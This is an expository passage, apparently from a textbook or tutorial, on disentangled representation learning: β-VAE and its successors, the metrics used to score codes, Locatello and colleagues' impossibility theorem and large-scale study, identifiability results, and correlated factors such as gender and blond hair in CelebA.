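InfoGAN is a GAN trained so that another network can recover part of the code from the generated image. The β-VAE matched the network of Kulkarni and colleagues, which was trained on batches that each varied one known factor. Oddly, the table also shows that principal component analysis, a linear method that finds the directions in which the pixels vary most, beat both InfoGAN and the ordinary VAE.

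The 99.2 percent figure describes the better runs. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different random seeds, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude runs that had diverged. A high score also doesn't mean that the factor values are easy to read. When they trained linear classifiers to read the values themselves from the β-VAE's code, accuracy averaged 43.0 percent over all five factors, against 21.8 percent for the ordinary VAE. The β-VAE's accuracy for shape was 50.1 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three shapes.

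Labels can also influence the model through the choice of β. Higgins and colleagues suggested that if some images have labels, one can compute the score for several values of β and keep the value that scores best. Without labels, one can choose β by looking at how changing each number affects the image. On dSprites, the two methods gave nearly the same β.

Another experiment from 2016 suggests how such a model divides up the data when the statistics don't match the factors its designers would list. The images showed an amoeba-like figure with four arms, whose lengths were linked in two pairs. The model used one number for each pair, plus a third that acted as a switch for one of them, whereas someone listing the factors by eye might well have written down four arm lengths.

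### Why a factor might get a number to itself

Nothing in the β-VAE's objective refers to size or position, and the bell curve *p*(*z*) has the same form in every direction, so it isn't obvious why each number should vary with a single factor rather than a mixture. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) proposes an explanation based on capacity.

When the code has little capacity, the clouds of codes for different images overlap, so a single code could have come from more than one image. This adds the least reconstruction error when the images with overlapping clouds look alike. Training therefore favours a code in which small steps produce small changes in the image. Burgess and colleagues showed this with images of a blurred spot placed anywhere on a black canvas. An ordinary VAE spread the spot's two coordinates over four numbers, and in some places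 a small step in the code made the spot jump. With β = 150, the model used only two numbers, and the spot moved smoothly as they changed.

Smoothness alone doesn't rule out mixtures, but factors also differ in how much they matter for the reconstruction. An error of a few pixels in a shape's position ruins the match, while a small error in its rotation does little harm, so an efficient code stores position more precisely. The encoder can choose the amount of noise for each number separately, but not for each factor mixed into the same number.

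The two face codes from the first section show the consequence. In code A, (*h*, *g*), lowering the noise on the second number lets the code record glasses more precisely than hair colour. In code B, (*h* + *g*, *h* − *g*), recovering either factor uses both numbers equally, so noise in either number affects both factors equally, and no choice of noise makes glasses more precise than hair colour. Code A is therefore more efficient when one factor matters more than the other.

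By this argument, nothing fixes the axes when two factors matter equally, as horizontal and vertical position do in dSprites. The numbers the β-VAE used for position still lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues described such alignment as very common but not guaranteed.

Burgess and colleagues tested part of their account by giving a decoder the true factors, each blurred by a learned amount of noise, and raising the total capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, only the two position factors carried any information, in equal amounts. Size began to carry information at about 6 nats, followed by shape and orientation. The reconstructed images showed the right position at 3.1 nats, the right size at 7.3, the right shape at 15.4 and the right orientation at 23.8. Because the experiment supplied the factors, it shows how much each one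 helps the decoder, but not that a VAE would find them by itself.

They then built the gradual increase into the training of a β-VAE, with the objective

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − γ |KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) − *C*|.

The large weight γ = 1,000 holds the KL term close to the target *C*, which rose from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps on dSprites. On a coloured version of the data, separate numbers came to control position, size, shape, rotation and three aspects of colour, and the images were much sharper than with a fixed β. Burgess and colleagues judged these results by eye and reported no disentanglement scores. For images of chairs rendered from computer models, they wrote that it was unclear what the disentangled axes should correspond to.

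### Penalising dependence alone

Two groups independently found a more selective penalty: Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. Both started by splitting the KL term. In the version of Chen and colleagues, its average over the data equals

*I*(*x*; *z*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ ∏*ⱼ* *q*(*zⱼ*)) + Σ*ⱼ* KL(*q*(*zⱼ*) ‖ *p*(*zⱼ*)),

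where *q*(*z*) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. The first part is the information that the code carries about the image. The second, the *total correlation*, is zero only if the numbers in the code are independent of one another across the data. The third keeps the distribution of each single number close to its bell curve. A β-VAE multiplies all three by β, so it discourages information about the image as strongly as dependence between the numbers.

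If all four faces are equally common, each number in code B has an entropy of 1.5 bits, but the pair has only 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. In code A, the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE's penalty. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β and leaves the penalty's other two parts unchanged. The two objectives are the same if γ = β − 1. Computing the total correlation exactly would require a pass through the whole data set at every step, so both methods estimate it, but in different ways.

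FactorVAE trains a discriminator, as a Fader Network does, but without attribute labels. Kim and Mnih took a batch of codes and shuffled each number separately among the images in the batch, which removes any dependence between the numbers. The discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. Shuffling code A produces only pairs that already occur, but shuffling code B can produce (2, 2), which the discriminator can detect because it belongs to no face. If *D*(*z*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that *z* is real, the average of log[*D*(*z*)/(1 − *D*(*z*))] over real codes approximates the total correlation. In practice this approximation was consistently too low, but training to reduce it still reduced the true value. Chen and colleagues instead estimated the total correlation with a weighted sum over each batch, which is also biased but needs no extra network.

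Low total correlation is not enough to show that a code is disentangled. A code that ignores the image entirely has a total correlation of zero, as Kim and Mnih pointed out, so one also has to check the reconstruction.

### More ways to score a code

Kim and Mnih also found a flaw in the β-VAE score. A code that misses one factor can still score 100 percent, because the classifier can infer that the missing factor is the fixed one when none of the numbers for the other factors stays constant. They showed a β-VAE that did not encode orientation but still got a perfect score. Their replacement, the *FactorVAE score*, also holds one factor fixed. It divides each number in the code by its standard deviation over the data and finds which one then varies least. A majority-vote classifier predicts the fixed factor from the position of that number, and the score is the classifier's accuracy.

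By this measure, FactorVAE's best average on dSprites was about 0.82 and the β-VAE's about 0.73, at about the same reconstruction error. Both methods found position and size but struggled with orientation and shape. Scores varied widely between runs. Chen and colleagues found that even with the β-TCVAE, about half the runs could still do poorly.

Chen and colleagues proposed the *mutual information gap* (MIG), which needs no classifier. For each factor *v*, one finds the two numbers in the code that share the most information with it, and computes

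[*I*(*z*₁; *v*) − *I*(*z*₂; *v*)] / *H*(*v*),

where *z*₁ is the best number, *z*₂ the runner-up and *H*(*v*) the entropy of the factor. The MIG is the average over all factors. It is 1 if one number determines each factor and no other number has any information about it. Storing a factor twice brings its gap down to 0.

Researchers in independent component analysis, a method for recovering independent sources from their mixtures, often use the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). They correlate every number in the code with every true factor, pair numbers and factors one to one to maximize the sum of the absolute correlations, and average those correlations over the pairs.

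The DCI scores of Eastwood and Williams separate *disentanglement*, *completeness* and *informativeness*, which correspond roughly to modularity, compactness and explicitness. One first trains a model to predict each factor from the code and records how important each number was for each prediction. For number *i*, let *Pᵢₖ* be the share of its total importance that belongs to factor *k*. With *K* factors, its disentanglement is

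*Dᵢ* = 1 + Σ*ₖ* *Pᵢₖ* log*_K* *Pᵢₖ*,

which is 1 minus the entropy of the shares, with logarithms to base *K*. Suppose there are two factors, hair colour and glasses:

| Share for hair colour | Share for glasses | Entropy | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the second factor has a share of only 10 percent, the number's score falls by nearly half. The score for the whole code is an average weighted by each number's importance, so numbers that no prediction uses have no effect.

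Completeness applies the same formula to each factor, using each number's share in predicting that factor. The code (*h*, *g*, *g*), which stores glasses twice, has a disentanglement of 1 because no number mixes factors. But if the two copies of *g* are equally important, the completeness for glasses is 0.37. Informativeness measures how accurately the trained model predicts the factors.

These scores can rank the same codes very differently. Code C below is (2*h* + *g*, *h* − 2*g*), so each number depends mainly on one factor but also partly on the other. The values hold when all four faces are equally common and DCI's importances come from a linear regression.

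| Score | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| FactorVAE score | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |

Code C gets full marks on the first two scores because fixing hair colour always reduces the variation in the first number more than in the second. Its MIG is 0 because either number alone identifies the face, and therefore both factors.

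### Faces without a list

All these scores require recorded factors. For data without them, Kim and Mnih wrote in 2018 that the only workable test was to inspect *latent traversals*. To make one, a researcher encodes an image, changes one number in steps while keeping the others fixed, and decodes the results. CelebA has forty labelled attributes, but Higgins and colleagues didn't use them in 2017, and Kim and Mnih listed CelebA among the data sets with unknown factors. People named the learned numbers by looking at rows of changing faces.

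For CelebA, Higgins and colleagues used a code of 32 numbers and β = 250. They found separate numbers for horizontal head angle, emotional expression, hairstyle (a fringe), skin colour and image saturation. Changing another number turned an elderly man into a younger woman. The ordinary VAE mixed head angle with expression, glasses and gender.

The β-VAE had mixed results on the three properties usually used to introduce this subject. It encoded gender and age in the same number. One could reasonably call that number entangled, although the model had no information that age and gender were supposed to be separate factors. Its hair factor captured style rather than colour. Higgins and colleagues also acknowledged that InfoGAN had sometimes isolated sunglasses where the β-VAE did not.

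Chen and colleagues reported 15 attributes that a β-TCVAE found on CelebA, among them gender, skin colour, face width, brightness and eye shadow. Some attributes shared a number, with one number controlling both glasses and moustaches and another both smiles and shadow. The β-TCVAE's gender number changed the facial features with less effect on face width than the β-VAE's did. Chen and colleagues could push this number far enough to generate bald women and women with moustaches, which they counted as a strength because such faces are rare in the data. Ridgeway had used bearded women as an example of what goes wrong when a model treats dependent factors as independent.

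A traversal shows that changing a number visibly changes a few chosen faces. Kim and Mnih warned that traversals are a poor basis for comparing methods, because one would have to inspect many faces, random seeds and stages of training, and the judgement would still be subjective. They called for a reliable score that doesn't need the true factors, and thought it could be tested against scores that use labels.

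### The same kind of benchmark in 2026

New methods no longer use the β-VAE's objective, but they mostly measure success the same way. Chi and colleagues use *flow matching*, in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise to an image along a path. A fixed encoder first compresses the image to *z*₁. The network then receives the point (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *tz*₁, where *z*₀ is noise and *t* is a time between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the velocity *z*₁ − *z*₀.

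A second encoder extracts a set of vectors from the image, 20 by default, each meant to represent one factor. At every location, the network divides its predicted velocity among these vectors in shares that add up to 1. To discourage overlap between the vectors' contributions, the training objective penalises the squared cosine of the angle between each pair.

On MPI3D-toy, the data set with seven factors, this method reached a FactorVAE score of 0.931 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.710. The FactorVAE model scored 0.152 and 0.240 on the same measures. Removing the overlap penalty, which was added to separate the factors, lowered the disentanglement to 0.637. Changing how the vectors enter the network lowered it further, to 0.440, so the design of the network mattered more than the penalty. On pictures of cars, the same model got a FactorVAE score of 0.980 but a disentanglement of only 0.487.

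Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, changed the form of the code instead. Their encoder produces one long vector,

*z* = *s*₁ ⊗ *v*₁ + … + *s_m* ⊗ *v_m*.

Each *sᵢ* is a fixed random vector that names a slot, and *vᵢ* is the slot's content. Circular convolution, written ⊗, combines two vectors into one of the same length. Combining *z* with an approximate inverse of *sᵢ* recovers a noisy copy of *vᵢ*. A small network cleans up this copy and replaces it with the nearest entry from a learned list. The decoder then rebuilds the image from the corrected contents. Ideally, one slot would hold an object's shape and another its colour.

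Velasquez Olivera and colleagues proved that the recovered contents become nearly independent as the vectors get longer. Across four data sets with known factors, their method averaged a DCI disentanglement of 0.67, compared with 0.31 for both the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE. A VQ-VAE, an older autoencoder whose codes also come from a learned list, reached 0.62 without the slots, so much of the improvement may come from discrete codes.

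Neither method uses factor labels in its training objective, and both papers include tests beyond the standard scores. Chi and colleagues swapped single vectors between two images and checked whether only one property, such as the colour of a wall, changed. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues did the same with slots, and also measured how well images could still be reconstructed after adding noise to the code. Chi and colleagues also tested their method on real faces from CelebA, but their score there still depends on the dataset's labels, because it compares how well the best and second-best single numbers predict each attribute's label. FactorVAE scored 0.137 and their method scored 0.913.

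The list of factors can also affect the size of the code. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues gave every model 1.5 times as many parts as the data set had known factors, because factors have to share parts when there are too few, and each part gets noisier when there are too many. This rule can be used only when someone has already listed the factors. Chi and colleagues instead used 20 vectors by default for every data set. When they raised the number from 10 to 30 on MPI3D-toy, disentanglement rose from 0.649 to 0.757, but completeness fell from 0.609 to 0.573 as the information about each factor spread over more of the code.

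## Why data alone cannot settle the factors: the impossibility theorem and the 14,000-model study

The β-VAE and its successors search unlabelled images for independent numbers, called factors, that could have generated them. Locatello and colleagues proved that this search never has a unique answer. Whatever independent factors produced the images, infinitely many other sets of independent factors would have produced the same images equally often, and each factor in those sets mixes all the original ones. Locatello and colleagues then trained thousands of models to see how much this matters in practice.

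### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose that each face depends on two continuous factors, the lightness of the hair, *h*, and the darkness of the lenses, *g*, with 0 as the average of each. The factors are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) of width 1. The density of a pair is then

*p*(*h*, *g*) = (1/2π) exp(−(*h*² + *g*²)/2),

which depends only on the pair's distance from (0, 0). Rotating the plane about that point therefore leaves the distribution unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new factors,

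*a* = (*h* − *g*)/√2 and *b* = (*h* + *g*)/√2.

Apart from order and scale, these are the two numbers of code B from the first section.

| Face | Old factors (*h*, *g*) | New factors (*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Lighter hair | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Darker lenses | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Lightening the hair changes both new factors, and so does darkening the lenses. Yet *a* and *b* are again independent, and each follows a bell curve of width 1.

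Let *D*(*h*, *g*) be the process that draws the face. A second process could take *a* and *b*, rotate them back to *h* and *g*, and then draw the face with *D*. Both processes start from two independent Gaussian numbers, and any given face is equally likely under either. An encoder that recovers *h* and *g* is perfectly disentangled if the first process generated the data and entangled if the second did. Most people would find *a* an odd factor, since it is high for light-haired people with clear lenses, but no one could tell from the images alone which process generated them.

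Theorem 1 generalises the example to any number *d* > 1 of factors. Let *z* be a list of independent factors with density *p*(*z*) = ∏*ᵢ* *p*(*zᵢ*). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f*, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, that satisfy two conditions:

- ∂*fᵢ*(*u*)/∂*uⱼ* ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j* and almost all *u*. Every new factor changes whenever any single old factor changes.
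- *P*(*f*(*z*) ≤ *u*) = *P*(*z* ≤ *u*) for all *u*. The new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones.

### When the distribution has no rotational symmetry

A plain rotation works only for Gaussian factors. If both factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their pairs fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which is a different distribution. The proof avoids this by making the factors Gaussian before it rotates them:

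1. Replace the value of each factor by its rank, the probability of a value no higher than this one. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each rank by the value that has the same rank in a bell curve of width 1.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian numbers.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each number gets its original distribution back.

Only step 3, the rotation, mixes the factors, because the other steps treat each one separately. For two evenly spread factors, the pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) after step 2, (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation and (0.76, 0.76) at the end. Raising only the second factor to 0.84 changes the result to (0.50, 0.92), so both new factors change. The new pairs still fill the original square evenly. Any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees would also work, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

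The theorem assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the factors have a density, which excludes yes-or-no factors. Those can be ambiguous too. Let *h* and *g* be +1 or −1 again, as in the first section, with all four combinations equally common. In the code (*h*, *h* × *g*), the second number is +1 for blond people with glasses and for dark-haired people without them, and −1 for everyone else. The two numbers in this code are independent, just as *h* and *g* are, so a test for independence can't distinguish it from (*h*, *g*).

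*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the impossibility result holds even with infinite data, whereas simple methods that learn from labels become reliable with that much data. The theorem covers arbitrary data, however, and real images may have structure that narrows the possible solutions. Locatello and colleagues concluded that unsupervised methods need an *inductive bias*, a built-in assumption that makes a method prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. The data must also suit that bias, or the method will consistently find the wrong factors.

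### The same problem in signal separation

Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA) had met this problem two decades earlier. In linear ICA, every measurement is a weighted sum of independent sources. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes when the data determine these sources. If the sources are Gaussian, a rotation always remains undetermined, as with *h* and *g*. Non-Gaussian sources remove this ambiguity. For example, two evenly spread sources fill a square. Rotating the square gives the diamond, where the second number must be near the middle of its range whenever the first is near its maximum. The rotated numbers are therefore dependent, so a search for independent ones rejects them.

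This solution fails if the sources can mix in any nonlinear way. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and a journal article with their results followed in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) restates a central step: for any two random variables *x*₁ and *x*₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of *x*₁. One such function is the rank of *x*₂ among cases with the same *x*₁,

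*r*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *P*(*X*₂ ≤ *x*₂ | *X*₁ = *x*₁).

If *x*₁ is height and *x*₂ is weight, let *r* be a person's weight rank among people of the same height. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, so *r* is independent of height, and the two together determine the person's weight. We could also keep weight and rank people's heights among those of equal weight. The variables in each pair are independent, and each pair keeps all the information. Any measured variable could therefore count as an independent source by this standard, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* calls absurd. Requiring non-Gaussian sources no longer helps, because a nonlinear function can give each variable any continuous distribution.

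Locatello and colleagues acknowledged this history. They described their main addition as the explicit construction of factors that are completely entangled with the originals.

### Six methods, eight data sets, fifty seeds

A theorem about arbitrary data does not show how well the methods work on the images researchers use. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). The 2020 journal version added the MPI3D data set, which raised the total to more than 14,000 models.

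The six methods were the β-VAE, Burgess and colleagues' version of it with capacity that grows during training, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE, and two variants of DIP-VAE, which pushes the covariances between the numbers in the code towards 0 and their variances towards 1. Each method ran with six penalty strengths and fifty random seeds on each of eight data sets, for a total of 14,400 runs. The seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. All models used the same network design and a code of ten numbers. The data sets included dSprites and three harder versions of it, one of which placed the shapes on patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*.

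Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of method explained, on average, 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent was due to the seed. Running the same program again with a new seed could therefore matter about as much as switching methods. The shares varied widely across metrics and data sets. Method and strength explained 77 percent of the variance in DCI disentanglement on dSprites, but only 5 percent of the variance in the β-VAE score on a data set of cars. No method was consistently the best, and in many cases a good run with a poor penalty strength beat a bad run with a good penalty strength.

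The dependence on seeds would be a minor problem if one could train fifty models and recognise the good ones. Locatello and colleagues tried to identify good models using quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the total correlation. None of these consistently predicted the disentanglement scores.

They also tested whether good settings carry over from one data set to another. They picked the method and strength that did best on one score, with one seed and one data set, and compared this choice with a randomly selected model under a new seed. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well. Choosing at random would give about 50 percent.

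| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Reaching 81.9 percent requires labels for the data set of interest. A researcher with labels only for other data would do little better than chance, and still could not tell a good seed from a bad one. Locatello and colleagues argued that researchers with labels for choosing a model could also use them in training, and should then compare their results with supervised methods. By that standard, the β-VAE's high score on dSprites was partly a supervised result, because Higgins and colleagues had discarded the lower-scoring runs.

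Even with labels, the choice of score affects which model looks best. Locatello and colleagues show two models whose traversals look about equally disentangled. The first has a mutual information gap (MIG) of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the second has 0.33 and 0.94. Of these two scores, only the MIG penalises a code for spreading a factor over several numbers.

Most of the penalties act on codes that include the encoder's noise, and the study found that they made the numbers in those codes nearly uncorrelated. But researchers normally use the noise-free mean code, and stronger penalties in the β-VAE and β-TCVAE made the numbers in that code more dependent on one another. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations in the mean code directly, avoided this.

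The test conditions probably suited the methods, because most of the images were artificial, with a few independent factors whose values were equally common. But Locatello and colleagues varied only the penalty strength and the seed, so some methods might have done better with another network design or with penalty strengths outside the tested range.

### Why VAEs disentangle at all

On dSprites, β-VAEs give position and size their own numbers more often than chance alone would explain. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the noise the encoder adds to the code. They first proved that the VAE's objective has no preferred axes if the noise can take any form, because rotating the code and rotating it back in the decoder leaves the objective's value unchanged. In practice, however, the encoder adds noise to each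 number independently, a restriction that Burgess and colleagues had already used in their explanation.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a decoder that turns a code (*x*, *y*) into three values, 4*x* + *y*, −3*x* + *y* and 5*x* − *y*. If the noise in *x* and *y* has variances σ*ₓ*² and σ*ᵧ*², it adds an average squared error of

50σ*ₓ*² + 3σ*ᵧ*²,

because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. For a given capacity, the product σ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ* is fixed, so storing one number more precisely means storing the other less precisely. The best division stores *x* precisely and *y* coarsely, which gives an error of 24.5 times that product.

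If we now rotate the code by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to compensate, the output without noise is exactly the same as before. With noise, the error becomes 30.5σ*ₓ*² + 22.5σ*ᵧ*². Even the best division gives 52.4 times the product, more than twice as much as before the rotation, because neither number can now be stored coarsely.

In general, the error is smallest when the numbers in the code change the output in perpendicular directions. Two changes to an image are perpendicular if, for example, they affect different pixels. Rolínek and colleagues proved that the same holds locally for nonlinear decoders, under conditions that VAEs met for most of their training. They assume that designers chose independent noise mainly to simplify the computation, so the preference for perpendicular directions seems to be an accident.

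To test the explanation, they let the noise in different numbers be correlated, which again makes the objective unaffected by rotation. On dSprites, the β-VAE's average disentanglement, measured with a variant of the MIG, fell from 0.33 to 0.12. An ordinary autoencoder without noise scored 0.09. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* reports a similar experiment from 2026, in which a more flexible form of noise lowered the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D, a set of artificial 3D scenes. Because this noise left the pressure towards independent numbers in place, that pressure can't be the whole reason VAEs disentangle.

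Both experiments are consistent with the theorem. VAEs have an inductive bias towards latent variables with perpendicular effects on the image, and the factors in the standard test images often fit this bias. As in Burgess and colleagues' account, the bias doesn't separate two factors that matter equally.

### Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

Researchers can also state an assumption about the images and prove that it determines the factors, instead of relying on an accidental bias. One such assumption, *local isometry*, is that small steps of equal size in any factor change the image by equal amounts, and that different factors change it in perpendicular directions. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, credit Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), among others, with showing that this assumption makes the factors identifiable under suitable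 conditions.

Local isometry excludes most of the alternatives in the impossibility proof. If two sets of factors both preserve small distances, they can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. The function that took (0.84, 0.50) to (0.76, 0.76) stretches some parts of the square and compresses others, so it is excluded. This leaves the problem of linear ICA, where independence determines the factors if at most one is Gaussian. The hair and lenses example has two Gaussian factors, so it would stay ambiguous.

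Gupta and colleagues object that even simple images violate local isometry. Their example is a coloured object on a black background, with hue and size as independent factors. Changing the hue affects every pixel of the object, while changing the size affects only the pixels along its edge. If the object becomes four times as wide, a step in hue changes the image four times as much as before, but a step in size changes it only twice as much, so no fixed choice of units can keep the two effects equal.

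*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* drops the requirement of equal effects but still requires perpendicular directions. It proves that independent factors are then identifiable if at most one is Gaussian. Dependent factors are also identifiable, as long as every combination of their values is possible, however rare. For example, temperature and altitude are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain combines high altitude with warmth. The proofs also need a technical condition that rules out interactions that appear only when several factors change at once.

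The accompanying experiments used 720 models and three, six or nine factors. Models with a penalty on non-perpendicular effects often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. Models without the penalty fitted the data equally well but failed to recover the factors. The data came from artificial functions that satisfied the assumption by design, so the experiments don't show how often real factors satisfy it. Hair colour and glasses may come close to satisfying it because they mostly affect different pixels. Turning the head and moving the camera sideways both shift the edges of the face, so their effects overlap.

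The paper presents its result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but the result doesn't contradict Theorem 1. It relies on the factors having perpendicular effects, which is the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary. Hue is difficult for this approach because the theory assumes that each factor has a range with two ends, whereas hues form a circle.

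Gupta and colleagues instead ask the user to supply the shape of the space of factors. For hue and size, their method, FactoMap, uses a cone on which the hues form rings that widen as the object grows. It places template images at points on the cone and trains neighbouring templates to resemble similar images. Moving around the cone took the templates through the whole circle of hues, while the β-VAE coordinate most closely related to hue covered only part of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single coordinate most informative about hue scored 0.89 for FactoMap and 0.67 for the β-VAE. For size, the β-VAE did better, with 0.87 against 0.78. Gupta and colleagues tested only two factors at a time. FactoMap receives no factor labels, but the user had to know beforehand that one of the factors was circular, which is another kind of prior knowledge.

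### Whether disentangled codes are useful

Researchers often justify disentanglement by its expected benefits, especially the need for fewer training examples on later tasks. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each model's code. They divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a ratio close to 1 means the classifiers learned quickly. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. On dSprites and its variants, these models did tend to have higher accuracy, but some of the scores may partly measure how much information a code contains, which would produce the same pattern.

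The study was a weak test of the benefits of disentanglement, as Locatello and colleagues partly acknowledged. Few of the models were well disentangled, and predicting one factor at a time makes little use of the separation between factors.

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues, 2019) used a harder task, modelled on the picture puzzles in intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. Within each row, one to three factors stay constant, such as the object's colour, and the solver has to choose the missing picture from six candidates. The researchers trained ten puzzle-solving networks on the codes from each of 360 unsupervised models, 3,600 networks in total.

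Networks that used more disentangled codes learned faster. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores best predicted accuracy early in training, while the MIG was a weaker predictor. Van Steenkiste and colleagues note that the best predictors mostly measure modularity (at most one factor per number), which may matter more here than compactness. The advantage was clearest in the first 20,000 training steps and had largely disappeared by step 100,000, when the reconstruction error predicted accuracy better. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so even the "few-sample" phase included up to 640,000 puzzles. The experiment therefore doesn't show that disentangled codes help when only a few hundred examples are available.

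Separating the factors is also expected to help a model handle new combinations of them. For example, a model that has seen squares on the left and hearts on both sides should be able to represent a square on the right. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tested this with codes much better disentangled than those in the large study. The model received two images and an instruction to transfer one property, such as shape, from the second image to the first. This partial supervision produced codes in which nearly every factor had its own number.

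Montero and colleagues removed certain combinations from the training images: all squares in the right half of dSprites, and all pill-shaped objects in one half of the colour range in Shapes3D. When given a square on the right, the models typically drew an object in the correct place but with the wrong shape, such as an ellipse. The error came partly from the encoder, which assigned the unfamiliar squares to the wrong part of the code. Encoders trained directly on the true factor values made similar errors, so even full labels didn't solve the problem when whole ranges of combinations were missing.

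The models did correctly reconstruct some new combinations, such as pairs of floor and wall colours that never appeared together in training. Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to how the factors produce the image. Floor colour and wall colour determine separate pixels, so a model can learn each one independently, but shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the model also has to learn how they interact.

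## Correlated factors such as gender and hair colour, and what a few labels change

Most of the test images used to develop the β-VAE and its successors were designed to have independent factors, but in photographs of real people, factors are often correlated. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, counted only 1,387 images of blond men among CelebA's 162,770 training images. *ExMap* (2024) gives counts for all four combinations of the labels "male" and "blond hair", which add up to the same total, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives the same counts.

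| | Blond | Not blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 | 2.0% |
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 | 24.2% |
| All | 24,267 | 138,503 | 14.9% |

Women in this collection are about twelve times as likely to be blond as men. If hair colour and gender were independent, 14.9 percent of the men would be blond too, or about 10,200 men instead of 1,387. With *a* blond men, *b* other men, *c* blond women and *d* other women, the correlation between the two labels is

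(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)) = −0.31.

A correlation of 0 would mean that the labels are independent. The true correlation may be stronger than −0.31, because some of the 1,387 people labelled as blond men are probably women. Wu and colleagues judged 4 percent of the "male" labels wrong, which would be about 2,700 training images. If a quarter of those images show blond women, these women make up nearly half of the 1,387.

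The imbalance causes errors even in a model trained on every hair label. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise blond hair. It was right on 94.8 percent of the test images but only 41.1 percent of the images of blond men, its worst group. It had learned to treat gender as evidence about hair colour. They then trained classifiers to reduce the error on whichever of the four groups had the highest error, with extra measures against memorising the training images. In a comparison with tuned settings, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.8 to 88.9 percent and lowered average accuracy from 94.9 to 92.9 percent.

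This remedy needs a gender label for every training image, though an imperfect substitute also helps. In another experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the "male" label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst-performing original group was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the gender label and 37.8 percent with ordinary training.

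### Why a search for independent numbers mixes correlated factors

The objective of an unsupervised VAE favours mixing correlated factors. FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, the dependence between the numbers in the code. On CelebA's training images, a code with one number for gender and one for blond hair would have a total correlation of about 0.08 bits. A code that mixes the two factors can reduce this to zero.

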